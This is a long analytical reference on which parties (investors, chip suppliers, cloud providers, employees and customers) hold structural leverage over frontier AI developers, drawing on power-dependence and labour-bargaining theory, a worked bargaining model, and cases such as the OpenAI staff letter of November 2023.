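# Who can constrain frontier AI developers: employees, chip suppliers, cloud providers, investors and customers

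## What frontier AI developers depend on

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Most developers depend on others for most of what this requires. Investors and lenders provide large sums of money, chip companies provide specialised chips, cloud providers (firms that rent out computing over the internet) provide data centres with enough electricity to run the chips, employees provide the expertise to use them well, and consumers, businesses and governments pay for the finished product. Any of these parties could in principle try to change what the developer does by withholding what it provides.

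The list of frontier AI developers changes as models improve. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024), which mapped the industry, set the threshold at models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would be far behind today. In late 2026, any list would include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Which of them leads depends on the test. OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on several coding and mathematics benchmarks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are close enough behind to count. Whether Chinese developers such as DeepSeek count depends on how far behind a developer can be and still be included.

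Constraining a developer means making it stop, slow down, change course or accept conditions it would not have chosen. There are cases of each, though some are clearer than others.

Export controls come closest to stopping a developer. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) reports that by 2023 the US government had barred the chip designer Nvidia from selling its two best AI chips in China, which ruled out any lawful training run there that needed new ones. Problems with financing and power can slow a developer. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned 600-megawatt expansion of the data centre campus in Abilene, Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* attributes this to failed financing talks and a power supply that would not be ready for about a year. Nobody was trying to constrain OpenAI. It moved the capacity to other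 sites, so the delay may have been small.

In February 2026, the US government tried to redirect Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk in a dispute over the limits the company had placed on military use of its models. Anthropic sued. One judge ruled for the company and another, in a narrower case, ruled for the government. Both sides are appealing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Investment also often comes with conditions. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, describe how Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI required OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud, and how Amazon attached a similar term to its investment in Anthropic. Those terms have since loosened considerably. OpenAI trained Astra at a site that Oracle runs, and Anthropic now rents computing from Amazon's largest rivals.

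### One training run, from money to product

A training run is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. Computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. OpenAI described the GPT-6 Astra training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A GPU is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once, and training consists mostly of such calculations.

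Frontier AI developers depend first on money from investors. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each, in a round that had grown to $122 billion by March. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI sought another $30 billion or more in the autumn, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as market conditions worsened. OpenAI needs outside money because it spends more than it earns. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives revenue of about $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

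The training run accounts for a modest part of this. Infobae puts it at between $500 million and $1 billion, assuming each GPU cost $2.50 to $3.50 an hour for 90 to 120 days. The arithmetic is correct, but Infobae names no source for the inputs, and the total excludes salaries and all earlier experiments. These omissions can be large. For GPT-4, Vipra and Myers West estimated about $50 million for a training run and probably more than $100 million including trial and error.

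Nvidia supplied Astra's chips. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, congratulated OpenAI on Astra and added that 400,000 GPUs were coming online next. Nvidia designs its chips but has no factories, so it depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to fabricate them, and TSMC uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

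The chips then need a building and a power supply. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the campus on Lancium's site, and Oracle runs it for OpenAI. The plan was for eight buildings drawing about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Infobae estimates that a run on 400,000 GPUs would need about that much power, including cooling. On the same assumptions, Astra's 100,000 GPUs would have drawn about 300 megawatts.

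Developers hire researchers and engineers individually, rather than contracting with a supplier as they do for other inputs, and pay them partly in company shares. At OpenAI, pay in shares came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine. There are not many of these researchers and engineers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in total at the end of September 2026, including sales staff and lawyers, according to the share prospectus cited in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

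Developers also need training data, which Gambacorta and Shreeti treat as a separate layer of the supply chain. They find it less concentrated than chips or cloud computing, although companies with private user data are gaining an advantage as good public data runs short.

Customers are at the end of the chain. OpenAI sells Astra through paid tiers of ChatGPT and through an API, which lets other companies connect their software to the model and pay by the amount of text processed. It also sells through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. ChatGPT has around 100 million paying users, about 8.5% of its weekly users.

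### Owning the chain and renting it

Google could do much of this in-house. Aguirre's map places its parent company, Alphabet, at the frontier in chip design, cloud services and AI models. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), installs them in its own data centres, and sells its models through its own products and cloud. It also has cash to spare. According to Hindustan Times, it has put about $23 billion into Anthropic, a direct competitor, and committed $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets. But Google has no chip factory. Aguirre's map shows it in neither fabrication nor lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, so it too relies on companies further up the supply chain, and it has to hire researchers as other developers do.

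Anthropic is near the other end, and its arrangements are the best documented of any developer's because it had to publish a prospectus before listing on Nasdaq in November 2026. It rents most of its computing capacity and runs its models on four families of chips: Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

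Developers do much of this renting through cloud commitments, in which they promise to pay a provider a minimum sum over several years whether or not they use the capacity. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion on these terms between April 2026 and July 2033, and can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Its minimums are $110 billion with Amazon, to 2036, and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, to 2033. A deal with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia capacity is much easier to leave, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

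Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments vary with what they include. Tom's Hardware added up every deal named in the prospectus and got $782 billion to $807 billion, a mix of minimums, caps and estimates. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, uses the company's own subtotals and gets $542 billion to $567 billion. The five largest deals would average about $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said that a company that buys computing for tenfold annual growth but grows only fivefold goes bankrupt.

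Anthropic has begun to depend less on its competitors' clouds. Under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, it still leases computing, but from partners that find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. The rent is $125.2 billion over five years.

The suppliers also provide a good part of the capital. Anthropic (2026) put the combined gross proceeds of its listing and a concurrent private share sale at about $119.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Of that, $26 billion came from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips, make parts for them or rent out machines that run on them. Lenders also provide money indirectly. In one arrangement, called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose raised $35 billion, mostly in debt that Broadcom backs, to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic.

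Frontier AI developers depend on Amazon, Google and Microsoft at nearly every step. Anthropic's prospectus calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the three companies' cloud marketplaces, where the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest.

OpenAI falls between Google and Anthropic in some respects, but it is much closer to Anthropic. It raises its money from outsiders, ran Astra on another company's chips in another company's buildings, and sells partly through other companies' clouds. The main difference from Anthropic is that OpenAI has a far larger consumer business of its own.

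### Who owns the company, and who votes

One corporate term that matters for anyone hoping to influence a developer from the inside is the public benefit corporation. Directors of an ordinary company work mainly for its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. The law does not rank these three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

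A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to decide shareholder matters, even if they own only a small part of the company. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Through a company they own, they also hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters but no claim on profits. A separate trust generally elects most of the directors, so the founders' majority of the votes does not give them control of the board. The section on investors, lenders and boards covers what each can do with its powers.

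### The inputs compared

The remaining developers have similar dependencies. Meta builds its own data centres and has a large advertising income, but it was also seeking up to $95 billion in outside funding in October 2026. xAI has merged into SpaceX, which owns enough Nvidia hardware to rent some of it to Anthropic. Chinese developers work under US export controls on chips. DeepSeek, the best known of them abroad, was close to completing a $12 billion funding round in October.

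The table leaves out researchers, because every developer hires them individually and every row would read the same.

| Developer | Capital | Chips | Data centres | Route to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owned: parent company's earnings | Owned design; outside factories make them | Owned | Owned: its products and its cloud |
| Meta | Mostly owned; also raising outside money | Bought from several suppliers | Mostly owned | Owned: its apps |
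| xAI | Through SpaceX, a listed company | Bought from one main supplier, Nvidia | Owned | Mostly owned |
| OpenAI | Bought from several: Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, investment funds | Bought from one supplier, Nvidia, for the Astra run | Rented from several, Oracle at the Astra site | Own app and API, plus two clouds |
| Anthropic | Bought from several: public shareholders, chip and cloud companies, lenders | Bought or rented from several, in four chip families | Rented from several | Own app and API, plus three clouds |
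| DeepSeek | Seeking outside investors | Bought from several, under export controls | Not well documented | Own app and API, plus free downloads |

The rows for Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are rougher than the others because none of them has itemised its AI suppliers as Anthropic has. Even Anthropic's record is incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings from that year and found eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, only four of which were named by both sides. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which its prospectus doesn't name.

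## What structural leverage is and how to test for it

If Nvidia stopped selling chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI would probably suffer far more, even though both would lose the same product, because Anthropic also runs its models on three other families of chips.

Structural leverage is the ability to harm a developer by withholding something it needs and cannot soon replace. A chip company or a group of engineers has this leverage only over a particular developer, and only until that developer can find other chips or other engineers.

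### Power as dependence

The idea goes back to an argument among sociologists. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, complained that his colleagues treated power as something a person has, and ranked people by how much of it they had. But someone may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another, so Emerson located power in the relationship instead. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and held that it equals B's dependence on A:

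$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants what A can provide. It shrinks as the same thing becomes easier for B to get elsewhere, taking into account the expense and effort of switching. One of Emerson's examples is a home builder who needs a loan. He depends more on a lender if he badly wants the house, and less if many other lenders are available.

A usually depends on B as well, which gives B power over A. A's advantage is how much its power over B exceeds B's power over it. If they are equally powerful, neither side dominates, but each may still have a great deal of control over the other. Anthropic and Amazon may be in this position, since Anthropic needs Amazon's cloud and Amazon is counting on Anthropic's long-term cloud payments.

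Power in this sense can exist without being used, and it shows only when A demands something that B doesn't want to do. A supplier that never asks a developer for anything leaves no evidence of how much it could get, so leverage is hard to measure from outside.

Emerson thought unequal relationships tend to change, and he listed four ways the weaker party can even them up. It can want less of what the stronger party offers, find another source, make itself more valuable to the stronger party, or join with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. Developers already do some of this. Anthropic, for example, uses four families of chips, which limits what any one chip company can demand of it. Developers also pay researchers in shares, which fits Emerson's observation that groups use status and money to keep their most valued members, who are often the likeliest to leave because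 other groups want them too. Employees' obvious move is to join together, since a developer can replace one engineer much more easily than a whole team.

### Scarcity, position and organisation

Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguished two sources of workers' power. Associational power comes from organising through unions, political parties, works councils or seats on company boards. Structural power comes from workers' position in the economy, and a single worker can have it without belonging to any organisation.

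Wright was mostly interested in associational power. He argued that employers lose as workers start to organise, but may begin to gain beyond some threshold, because strong worker organisations can help them solve problems that no employer can solve alone. Training is one example, because a company's rivals may hire the workers it trains. Competition between AI developers over safety might be another such problem, though Wright wrote about economic interests and never tested his model on anything like it.

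Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) divides structural power further, into marketplace and workplace bargaining power. According to a summary by rs21, a British socialist group, marketplace bargaining power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment or another source of income. Workplace bargaining power comes from a strategic location, where a stoppage by a few people halts the work of many others. A researcher whom rival developers would readily hire has marketplace power. A technician who keeps a large training run going may have workplace power, even if many people could learn the job.

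Skill is easy to confuse with strategic position because skilled people often hold strategic positions. Moody (2023), in *In Search of Worker Strategy*, traces the distinction to John Dunlop, an economist who dealt with unofficial strikes for the US government during the Second World War. Dunlop insisted that a strategic position depended on location in the production process, not on skill. The historian John Womack, whose book Moody was reviewing, gives the example of cleaners in a high-rise office building. Few people would call them highly skilled, but nobody can work there for long without them.

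The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure this kind of power, which he called "disruptive potential", in *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983) and a companion article published the following year. He used national input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other and so give some idea of how far a stoppage in one industry would spread. According to Moody, Perrone found that workers in more disruptive positions had somewhat higher wages but were not much more likely to strike. Moody suggests that the threat alone may have been enough to raise their pay. If so, counting strikes would badly understate leverage. But Perrone's results can't establish that the threat raised pay, since other differences between industries could also affect both wages and strikes.

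A good position can also be useless without organisation. Katy Fox-Hodess, whom Moody quotes, studied dockworkers in Latin America and found that they often couldn't use their position in countries where unions were weak. She also warned that the more strategic an industry is, the more likely the state is to step in. In 2002 President George W. Bush used a federal labour law, the Taft-Hartley Act, to stop action by dockworkers on the US west coast, and the Biden administration later blocked a strike by railway workers. Anyone who stopped a frontier AI developer's work would also risk state intervention, since governments already treat the technology as a matter of national strength.

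People with leverage over an organisation can leave it or try to improve it from within. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes his definition of voice as the attempt to "change, rather than escape from" an objectionable state of affairs. A strike is voice backed by a temporary withdrawal of work. A resignation is exit, which withdraws the person's work permanently but also ends their say inside the company. Exit and voice can support each other, because management has more reason to listen to people who could easily leave.

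### Other ways to influence a developer

Four other kinds of influence can change a developer's mind. They resemble structural leverage, and real cases often mix them.

Formal authority is a legal right to decide, like a board's vote or a regulator's order. Emerson thought of it as power that a group has approved for particular purposes. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the demand, but they would side with the lecturer if the dean told him to polish the dean's car. US export controls on chips are a borderline case. American officials have authority over Nvidia but not over DeepSeek. Their order not to sell affects DeepSeek through structural leverage, because it hurts DeepSeek only if the company can't soon get equally good chips elsewhere. The section on chip makers covers theories of chokepoints, which deal with cases like this.

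Persuasion changes what the developer believes or wants without threatening it. Afterwards, it can be hard to tell persuasion from leverage. In April 2018, fifty researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) because one of its centres was working with an arms company, Hanwha Systems. According to Belfield, KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves. If KAIST gave in because it feared losing its collaborators, the boycott was leverage. If KAIST had never meant to build such weapons, or found the objections convincing, the boycott mattered mainly because it raised the issue.

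Public pressure works through a developer's reputation with customers, politicians and possible recruits. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment at the company. Belfield reports that this contributed to the end of forced arbitration for full-time staff, which had kept their complaints out of court. The walkout took the form of a strike, but a company the size of Google can probably absorb a day's lost work, so most of the effect likely came from the publicity or from fear of another, longer walkout.

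Market power is the ability to get a better price or better terms than competition would allow. Naidu notes in *Worker Collective Action in the 21th Century Labor Market* that economists usually respond to talk of power by saying that perfect competition and perfect information leave no room for it. The same holds for structural leverage, because a developer that could replace any supplier at once and at the same price would have no reason to fear losing one. Market power and structural leverage differ mostly in what is demanded. Nvidia uses market power if it charges a high price for its chips, and it would use structural leverage if it refused to sell to a developer until the developer accepted outside safety tests. Microsoft's early requirement that OpenAI use only its cloud falls in between, because it was a commercial term that benefited Microsoft but also limited what OpenAI could do.

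Political economists also write about the structural power of capital, meaning the power investors have over governments that need their investment. The section on investors covers this.

### Five questions

The rest of the reference puts the same five questions to each group that might constrain a developer.

1. Does the developer need what the actor supplies? The best evidence is what would stop without it, and how soon.
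2. How long is the replacement time? This runs from the day the supply stops to the day the developer has something nearly as good from someone else.
3. Can the holders act as one? If half of them carry on supplying the developer, the other half may achieve little.
4. Can they bear the cost of withholding? They may lose income, a customer or a job, and they may owe damages under a contract.
5. Do they want the constraint? Many who could stop a developer have good reasons to want it to go faster.

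Emerson's theory covers most of these questions. Need and replacement time correspond to the two factors that determine how much the developer depends on the holders. Holders who act together form what he calls a coalition, and what they lose by withholding reflects how much they depend on the developer. The theory helps much less with the last question, because it starts with someone who already wants something and makes a demand.

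Labour economists can usually skip the question of whether a group wants to use its leverage, since they can assume that workers want higher wages. With AI safety, this may be the hardest question. Employees paid in shares lose money if the company slows down, and so do chip companies and cloud providers. Some may want to constrain developers anyway, but we need evidence of that and can't infer it from their power.

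The answers affect each other. Replacement time depends on how many holders act together. If Anthropic lost one of its four chip families, it could move some of its work to the others, but it could not do so if it lost all four. Law can change several answers at once. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, in *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions* (2010), point out that a government strengthens unions if it stops employers from permanently replacing strikers, and weakens them if it bans secondary boycotts, in which workers pressure one company by targeting another that deals with it.

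### A worked bargain

In *The Theory of Wages*, the economist John Hicks (1932) gave the classic account of this kind of bargain, using two curves drawn against the length of a possible strike. Pantsios and Polachek (2017) explain how they work. The employer's concession curve shows the highest wage the employer would agree to in order to avoid a strike of that length. It rises as the strike gets longer, then levels off where even higher wages might bankrupt the company. The union's resistance curve shows the lowest wage the union would accept to avoid the same strike. It slopes down because a long strike costs its members more. The best wage a skilled union negotiator can hope for is where the curves cross.

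Hicks later turned against the book. Flatau (2002), in *Hicks's The Theory Of Wages*, thinks he was too hard on himself and that the book anticipated later work, including in its analysis of strikes.

The version here is simpler than Hicks's and uses the time needed to find a replacement instead of bankruptcy. Suppose a stoppage costs the developer $100 million a week until it finds a replacement, and costs the holder, such as a group of employees or a supplier, $20 million a week. For comparison, OpenAI's revenue was about $770 million a week in the third quarter of 2026.

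If replacing the input takes ten weeks, the developer would lose $1 billion by sitting out the stoppage, so it would be willing to make any concession that costs less than that. If replacement takes two weeks, the limit is $200 million. Suppose the holder wants a round of safety tests that would delay a product and cost the developer $300 million. The developer might agree if it faced ten weeks without the input, but it would be better off refusing if it faced two.

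This assumes that the developer believes the threat. Lasting the full ten weeks would cost the holder $200 million. If the holder can afford to lose only $100 million, it will have to give in after five weeks, and a developer that knows this will expect to lose at most $500 million. If replacement takes two weeks, the holder needs only $40 million to last that long, so the threat is entirely believable, but the developer has much less to lose.

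Now give the holder a better outside option, meaning a better alternative if the bargain fails. Suppose it can earn $15 million a week elsewhere during the stoppage. Engineers might take other work, or a chip company might sell the same chips to someone else. The holder's loss falls to $5 million a week, and it can now afford to last all ten weeks. In symbols, the largest concession is

$$C = D \times \min\left(T, \frac{B}{H}\right)$$

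where D is the developer's weekly loss, T the replacement time in weeks, B the most the holder can afford to lose, and H the holder's weekly loss after any outside income.

| Replacement time | Holder's weekly loss | Cost of lasting until the replacement | How long the holder can last | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | $20 million | $200 million | 5 weeks | $500 million |
| 10 weeks | $5 million | $50 million | All 10 weeks | $1 billion |
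| 2 weeks | $20 million | $40 million | Both weeks | $200 million |
| 2 weeks | $5 million | $10 million | Both weeks | $200 million |

The outside option doubles the largest concession when replacement is slow. When replacement is fast, it leaves that maximum unchanged but can still increase what the holder actually gets. Suppose the concession is a payment and the two sides split evenly what they save by avoiding the stoppage. With a two-week replacement time, the holder would get $80 million without the outside income and $95 million with it. A longer replacement time would increase the payment by much more.

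Lasting conditions are harder to win than one-off concessions. *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* analyzes negotiations in which the threat changes partway through. In its formula, the settlement is an average of what each threat would bring by itself, weighted by the share of the remaining time over which that threat applies. In a three-year agreement, a threat that ends after ten weeks gets a weight of about 6%, and one that ends after two weeks gets about 1%. A holder that the developer will soon replace may therefore do better to ask for something hard to undo, such as the publication of a safety assessment, than for a permanent rule.

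The numbers don't show how losses change over time. A developer with a stock of the input may lose nothing at first, while one that is losing customers to a rival may lose more every week. The holder's losses may also continue after the stoppage, because a developer that has found another supplier may never return and an employee who has left may not get the job back. Such lasting losses would make the holder's threat less credible than it looks in the table.

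The two sides may also disagree about the numbers. If they agreed, they could settle immediately and avoid the losses, which is why Hicks concluded that most strikes result from faulty negotiation. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts*, offer a different explanation, in which the union doesn't know how much the company can afford and learns this from the dispute. A company that can afford little will hold out longer. They also find that strikes are more likely after unemployment falls, which fits the idea that a better outside option makes a threat easier to carry out.

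Replacement time is probably the most uncertain number in the case of AI developers. A developer has an incentive to say that it could replace a supplier or a research team quickly, and outsiders can seldom check this until the supplier or team withholds what it provides.

### Labour analysis applied to AI staff

Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made an early attempt to apply this kind of analysis to AI. He studied activism by what he called the AI community between 2013 and 2019. The community included academics and campaigners as well as company staff, but he focused on people in corporate and academic laboratories in the US and Europe. He asked why they had won some of their disputes and whether they would keep winning.

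His bargaining analysis uses Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's five factors for a union's power over an employer. They start from the same idea as the worked example, that a party has bargaining power if it can impose costs on the other side while keeping its own costs down. In their account, a union does better if the company can't stockpile its product, if production needs skilled workers who are hard to replace, and if the product is in high demand or has few substitutes. A union also does better if it is large and the employer is small, and if its members won't cross the picket line.

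Belfield thought that four of the five mostly favoured AI staff. Technology companies' products needed constant maintenance, and the companies couldn't run with only a few staff. Many sold to consumers, which made them sensitive to bad publicity. AI staff were scarce, and a 2018 newspaper report he cites put pay for specialists with little or no industry experience at $300,000 to $500,000 a year. AI staff also seemed willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

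Bargaining structure was the exception, because few technology workers belonged to unions and non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking publicly, even after they left their companies.

Belfield's account of the job market is out of date. He cites estimates of the worldwide talent pool that ranged from about 22,000 people to 300,000, so even then nobody knew how scarce AI researchers were. He expected the supply to grow as more students finished their degrees, but he couldn't tell whether demand would grow faster. He was also unsure whether a larger community, whose members hadn't all been to the same small conferences, would be as cohesive.

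His conclusions were cautious, and he did not test the main causal claim. He chose cases to illustrate activism, including several prominent successes, and did not systematically compare successes with failures. Nor did he estimate what a stoppage would have cost an employer or how long hiring new staff would have taken. High salaries are decent evidence of scarcity, but we can't infer from them whether a company would need a month or a year to replace a team.

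A further difficulty is that Belfield explains much the same successes in more than one way. Besides citing bargaining, he describes AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and want similar policies. Such a community influences people mainly by persuading them. In an appendix, he treats employees as veto players, people whose agreement is necessary before anything can change.

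In 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US military project that involved the company, and Google later announced that it would not renew the contract. Management may have feared resignations, found the objections persuasive, or worried about the company's public image. Each explanation fits, and Belfield doesn't have the evidence to choose between them. Employees can veto military work by refusing to do it only if their employer can't quickly find others who will.

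*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) extends Belfield's argument to international politics. By "AI workers", Reis means researchers and engineers in corporate and academic laboratories, not data labelers or content moderators. Reis argues that governments often gain from powerful companies and so have reason to rely on them instead of restraining them. But if AI companies now influence world politics, Reis argues, so do the people who build their systems, and these workers could push the companies in a better direction from below. To help them do so, Reis proposes working with them to design tools and exercises that prompt them to reflect on the political effects of their work.

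*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* is a position paper with no new evidence that this would work. Reis relies largely on Belfield for the claim that AI staff have bargaining power, and acknowledges that staff resistance seems to have weakened in recent years. Of the five questions, the proposal mainly concerns whether staff want a constraint and whether they could come to act together. It doesn't measure how quickly an employer could replace them or test whether reflection leads to action.

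A government that relies on AI companies for national power may be unwilling to regulate them, but it may be just as unwilling to let their employees stop work, as the US government was with dockworkers and railway workers. Reis does not address this consequence of the argument about governments.

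## How replaceable AI researchers are

People in the AI industry often describe frontier researchers as nearly irreplaceable, and a few probably are. A developer could replace most of its other engineers if they left one at a time, and its data labelers even more easily.

### How many people can advance a frontier model

The lowest estimate of how many people know how to make a state-of-the-art AI model is about 100. A venture capitalist who invests in AI heard this figure from an unnamed technologist and repeated it in *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay from early 2025. The investor thought the number had already grown by then.

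*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses a much wider count because it examines how governments could check that nobody was breaking an agreement to halt such research. Its estimates range from thousands, for the technical staff of frontier companies, to tens of millions, for all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

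Both estimates could be right. Perhaps 100 people could lead the building of a frontier model, while tens of thousands could contribute to one. But how long it takes to replace a particular researcher depends on how many people could take over that researcher's job, which neither estimate measures.

jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that very few of the 100 researchers could replace one another. Researchers specialise in areas such as model architecture, optimisation or numerical stability, and can't easily fill in for specialists in other areas. They also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, because there is no reliable recipe for training a better model. A developer that lost one of the 100 might therefore find only a handful of suitable replacements among the others, most of them working for its rivals. It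 could try to hire them, since California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

### What Meta's hiring did and did not achieve

Developers pay as if a few researchers were very hard to replace. Brookings put packages for standout researchers at $5 million or more a year. A year later, jhallard described offers from Meta in the tens of millions, and in May 2026 Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* mentioned billion-dollar packages but gave no example. jhallard guesses that a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. If that is roughly right, developers don't believe several good researchers can replace one outstanding one. But developers may pay some of that money just to keep top researchers away from competitors.

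In 2025, Meta used high pay to hire top researchers away from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to jhallard, it still hadn't regained its place among the leading US developers by early 2026. It has moved closer since then, so the hiring may have worked slowly. Still, one of the world's richest companies couldn't assemble a leading team within several months, which suggests that a developer that lost its whole team would need at least that long to recover.

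OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost some of their best people to Meta and stayed at the frontier. Several senior employees had earlier left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next year. Those departures eventually hurt OpenAI by creating a strong competitor, but they didn't stop its work. So frontier teams seem hard to build from nothing but fairly resilient to losing a few members.

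In a more pessimistic scenario imagined by jhallard, three or four crucial people leave within a month, forcing reorganisations that slow the whole company. The real departures are some evidence against this.

### Engineers and data annotators

Alexander Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind who wanted to stop Google from signing a military contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he recounts concluding that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but that it might listen if about ten people it could hardly replace were ready to leave. He hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, might be enough on his own. Google signed the contract anyway. Turner doesn't think Dean used his leverage to prevent it, so the theory remains untested.

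Ordinary engineers have less bargaining power than they used to. In the spring of 2026 Meta, which had been offering star researchers enormous pay, announced plans to cut more than 15,000 jobs, around 20% of its workforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*. Most of those people presumably had nothing to do with training models, but layoffs make it easier to fill any job that many engineers could do. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees' leverage and made it harder for them to organise.

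However, Turner's figure of 100 engineers is the wrong test for a strike. A company with thousands of engineers can cover for 100 departures while it hires, but if 2,000 leave together, there may be nobody left who knows how its systems work. US employers may permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions, as OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* explains. But they may still struggle to find and train replacements quickly.

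Data annotators, many of whom live in poorer countries, label, rate and clean the examples that models learn from. The Global Center on AI Governance calls the datasets they produce necessary for sustaining AI systems, which is probably true, but annotators have little structural leverage. Most of the work takes little training, and developers usually buy it through contractors, so they can move it to another contractor. Developers can also keep using the labels they already have, so a stoppage hurts them only when they need new ones. Doctors or mathematicians who write specialised examples would be harder to replace.

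The Global Center on AI Governance also cites research finding that African content moderators, who do related work, suffer more psychological distress than moderators elsewhere. One would expect poor conditions where workers are easy to replace, although they can have other causes.

### OpenAI in November 2023

No AI staff have threatened to leave more successfully than OpenAI's did in November 2023. On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Weekend talks about Altman's return failed, and late on Sunday the board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

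On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft's new AI group unless the board reinstated Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and then stepped down. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 by the end of the day. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and a Microsoft executive then publicly promised to match their pay. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

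The staff had almost everything a group needs for leverage. They acted together, OpenAI could not have operated without them, and replacing nine-tenths of a frontier team would probably have taken many months. They also had a very good outside option. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing and had rights to its technology, so they could have resumed much the same work at Microsoft. In the worked bargain's terms, their weekly loss from withholding their labour was close to zero.

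OpenAI's employees stood to gain financially from Altman's return, whatever other reasons they had for wanting it. Before his dismissal, they had been expecting to sell some of their shares to investors in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. A mass exit would have destroyed most of that value, but the dismissal had already put the sale in doubt, and his return rescued it.

Brookings presents the episode as evidence that AI staff hold unusual power, and it is good evidence that a united staff can defeat a board with full formal authority. It is harder to say how much the letter achieved by itself, because Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back. The staff also never had to carry out their threat to leave, so nobody knows how many would have done so.

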